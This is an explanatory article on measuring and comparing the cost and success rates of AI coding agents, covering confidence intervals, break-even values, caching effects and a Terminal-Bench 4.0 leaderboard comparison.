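| Method | 95% interval for $1.60 |
|---|---|
| allow for variation in cost only | $1.21 to $1.99 |
| treat cost and success as independent | $1.17 to $2.03 |
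| resample cost and success together | $1.12 to $2.08 |
| divide the ends of the two separate intervals | $1.09 to $2.25 |

The third row is right, except for a small approximation in its formula. A bootstrap does this automatically if each resampled task keeps both its cost and its result. A comparison of two agents uses the same resampled tasks for both and subtracts one agent's ratio from the other's in each resample.

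Cost per solved task is a poor way to choose between agents of different ability. Suppose that on 100 tasks, agent A solves 75 at $1.20 per task and agent B solves 60 at $0.90 per task. B costs less per solved task ($1.50 versus $1.60), but A solves 15 more tasks for an extra $30, or $2 per extra success. If a solved task is worth $5 to you, A is the better choice.

More generally,

break-even value = extra cost per task / extra pass rate

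The more expensive agent is worth its price if a solved task is worth more than the break-even value, which is the difference in cost divided by the difference in pass rate. This value is unstable when the pass rates are close, because the denominator could be almost zero or even negative. An evaluator who knows the value of a success can avoid the division by multiplying that value by the difference in success on each task, subtracting the difference in cost, and calculating a paired interval for the average. Health economists call this average the net benefit.

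### Two studies with intervals on cost differences

In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrote code repositories so that they looked different but behaved the same, for example by renaming variables or adding code that never runs. They tested four models in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, on 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro. Each agent attempted the original version of each task 20 times and 20 rewritten versions once each.

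On SWE-bench Verified, the rewriting raised the cost in all eight combinations of model and harness, by 4.0% to 22.9%, and every 95% interval excluded zero. These figures cover only successful attempts, so long failed attempts can't explain the increase. On SWE-bench Pro, cost rose by 8.8% to 12.6% in OpenCode but hardly changed in mini-SWE-agent. The change in pass rate was harder to measure. Across both benchmarks, the pass rate fell significantly in only 6 of 16 combinations, and never by more than 6.7 points.

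Mahmud and colleagues resampled the runs but kept the tasks fixed, so their intervals don't show how much the results would vary with other tasks. They also calculated the percentage change in cost for each task and then averaged the percentages. If one task goes from $0.10 to $0.20 and another from $10 to $9, the average change is +45%, even though the total cost falls by 9%. Someone paying the bill would also want to know the change in total cost.

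Smékal's main result has a much wider interval despite the large number of runs. Cutting a full task description down to a short user story raised the cost by 29.7%, with a 90% credible interval from 5.1% to 58.7%. A credible interval is the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, and this one has a 90% probability of containing the effect, given the model and its starting assumptions. The 95% interval runs from −0.3% to 66.8%, so it just includes zero.

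The interval is wide because it allows for differences between tasks, and there were only five. The increase was 13%, 16%, 21% and 24% on four of them and 115% on the fifth. More repeats would not have narrowed the interval much. The direction of the effect is fairly convincing because the increase appeared on all five tasks, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how common tasks like the fifth are.

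The studies also give conflicting evidence on whether the number of steps can stand in for cost. In Smékal's data, the logarithms of steps and cost have a correlation of 0.95. But when Claude Opus 4.5 worked on rewritten code in mini-SWE-agent, it took about 20% fewer steps and still cost 4.0% more, because it wrote more than twice as many tokens per step. The number of steps is a reliable proxy for cost only where someone has checked it against cost for the same model and harness.

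### What a margin on cost leaves out

*Identical Runs, Different Results* compares the cost of six harnesses in its flight-delay experiments. With the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, served by Ollama Cloud, the same job cost an average of $0.08 in the harness pi and $1.86 in Claude Code. These costs are calculated from list prices and recorded token counts, because the researchers paid a flat rate.

Most of the cost gap came from caching. The provider served 97% to 98% of pi's input from its cache, but only 2% to 11% of Claude Code's. If Claude Code had cached as much as pi, its tokens would have cost $0.20 per run. So caching accounts for a factor of about nine, and the rest is because Claude Code used more tokens.

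Each harness was run only three times. Claude Code's runs cost $1.41, $2.95 and $1.21, and pi's cost $0.08, $0.11 and $0.05, a 23-fold difference in mean cost. Logarithms are the better choice for comparing them, because Claude Code's costs vary much more than pi's in dollars but by a similar percentage. A t-test on the logarithms gives a p-value of about 0.001 and a 95% interval from 8-fold to about 60-fold. The same test on the dollar amounts gives p = 0.08, which would make the difference "not significant".

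Neither test shows whether the difference would appear in another setup. The caching fault was specific to one combination of harness, model and provider. Claude Code cached 96% to 97% of its input on a closely related model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, through the same provider. The fault affected all three runs in the same way, so more runs would only have given a more precise estimate of a cost that users with other setups might not pay.

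Cost calculations can also contain mistakes. Bai and colleagues list GPT-5's cached input at one tenth of the price of fresh input, but their published cost formula charges one fifth. If they used the formula as printed, it doubled the calculated cost of GPT-5's cached tokens in every run, so comparing the runs would not reveal the error.

Token counts don't depend on prices, but they are a poor substitute for cost. Weinberger and Hozez, who work at the company PointFive, tested a tool that shortens the output of commands before the model reads it. The tool cut the tokens in that output by 38.4%, but the billed cost rose by 6.8%. Command output had accounted for only about 3% of the cost. Shortening it can also remove information the model needs. The agent then searches again and resends the whole conversation with each extra step.

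The share of the cost that comes from each type of token also varies. Reading and writing the cache made up about 87% of the cost that Weinberger and Hozez could reconstruct. In Smékal's runs, output tokens made up 51% of the cost but only 2.7% of all tokens. The most useful cost report therefore gives the number of tokens of each type, the prices and the date, so readers can recalculate the cost when prices change.

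### Equal scores and unequal costs on Terminal-Bench 4.0

Snorkel AI listed these four agents at the top of the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard in October 2026. The last two columns are calculated from the others, and the last assumes that the total cost covers five trials of each of the 66 tasks.

| Agent | Score | Total cost | Tokens | Cost per million tokens | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
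| Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 64.8 ± 3.1 | $4.7k | 8.0 billion | $0.59 | $22 |
| Sonnet 5.5, Claude Code | 61.8 ± 2.9 | $7.3k | 19.4 billion | $0.38 | $36 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 58.2 ± 2.8 | $3.3k | 1.5 billion | $2.20 | $17 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Codex | 58.2 ± 3.1 | $0.6k | 1.5 billion | $0.40 | $3 |

Snorkel AI doesn't say how many trials the totals cover. Five per task is more likely than one, because Sonnet 5, lower down the list, used 21.6 billion tokens. At one trial per task, or 66 trials, that would be more than 300 million tokens per trial.

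Astra and Sol both succeeded in 192 of 330 trials, but Astra cost about five and a half times as much. Snorkel AI describes the margins on the scores as run-to-run variance, without saying whether they are standard deviations, confidence intervals or something else, and gives no margins for the costs.

The next table shows how large a difference in quality is possible despite the equal scores. The last column gives Astra's extra cost of $8.18 per trial divided by its advantage over Sol, assuming that advantage is the full margin.

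| If the printed margins are | Difference in score, with 95% margin | Break-even value of a solved task |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence intervals | 0.0 ± 4.2 | $200 |
| standard deviations of five runs | 0.0 ± 4.3 | $190 |
| half the range of five runs | 0.0 ± 3.7 | $220 |
| standard errors | 0.0 ± 8.2 | $100 |

The last row is unlikely because, with five trials per task, a standard error for run-to-run noise can't exceed 3.0 points at this score, and Sol's margin is 3.1. The first row fits best, as it did for version 2.1. On that reading, the scores support equivalence on these tasks to within 4 points, but not to within 3.

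The margin on the difference is wider for other tasks of the same kind. If the two agents' success rates correlate at 0.9 across tasks, the margin would be about 6 points and the break-even value would fall to about $130.

The missing margin on cost matters much less. If single trials vary as much as Smékal's and task costs are as uneven as agent A's, a total over 330 trials has a 95% margin of about 5%. Even a total over 66 trials would have a margin of only about 12%. Astra would still cost more than three times as much as Sol after allowing for the choice of tasks as well. The data are therefore enough to show that Sol is cheaper, but not to show which agent is better.

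Both agents used about 1.5 billion tokens, so the difference comes from price. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with a 90% discount on tokens read from the cache. Astra could average $2.20 per million only if at least about 85% of the tokens came from the cache. Without caching, the same run would still have scored 58.2% but would have cost more than $15,000.

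Sol is therefore the sensible default. Astra makes sense for someone who would pay $130 or more for one more solved task and has some other reason to think it is better, such as results on their own code. Running both agents on a sample of that code would be more informative than further trials on the leaderboard's tasks.

The money saved could also pay for more attempts. Five attempts by Sol cost about $9, compared with $10 for one by Astra. Sol's margin implies an ICC of about 0.66. With that ICC, and assuming that success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution (a common model), Sol would solve about 75% of the tasks at least once in five attempts. The extra attempts help only if the user can tell which attempt worked, for example by running a reliable set of tests.

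In the table, Opus 5.5 scored higher than Sonnet 5.5 and cost less. The difference in score is 3.0 ± 4.2 points, so Sonnet could be slightly better, but Opus is still the reasonable choice unless other evidence favours Sonnet.

Choosing between Opus 5.5 and Sol means weighing quality against cost. Opus solved 22 more of the 330 trials, a difference of 6.7 ± 4.4 points, and cost $4,100 more. That is about $190 for each extra success, or anywhere from $110 to $550 given the 4.4-point margin on the difference. A company might pay that for a repair that would take an engineer half a day, but probably not for routine edits.

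The ranking of models by cost can change with the setup, so readers should check it for their own. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Opus 5.5 in Claude Code cost more than Astra in Codex. In the Vals AI results for Terminal-Bench 2.1, where both models ran in Terminus 2, Opus cost less than half as much as Astra.

The benchmark has also changed since October. Artificial Analysis now lists version 4.1, which has the same 66 tasks but updated tests. Under the numbering scheme the Terminal-Bench team introduced with version 4.0, a change in the second number means evaluators re-mark existing attempts without rerunning them. An agent's pass rate and cost per success can therefore change between 4.0 and 4.1 while its total cost stays the same.
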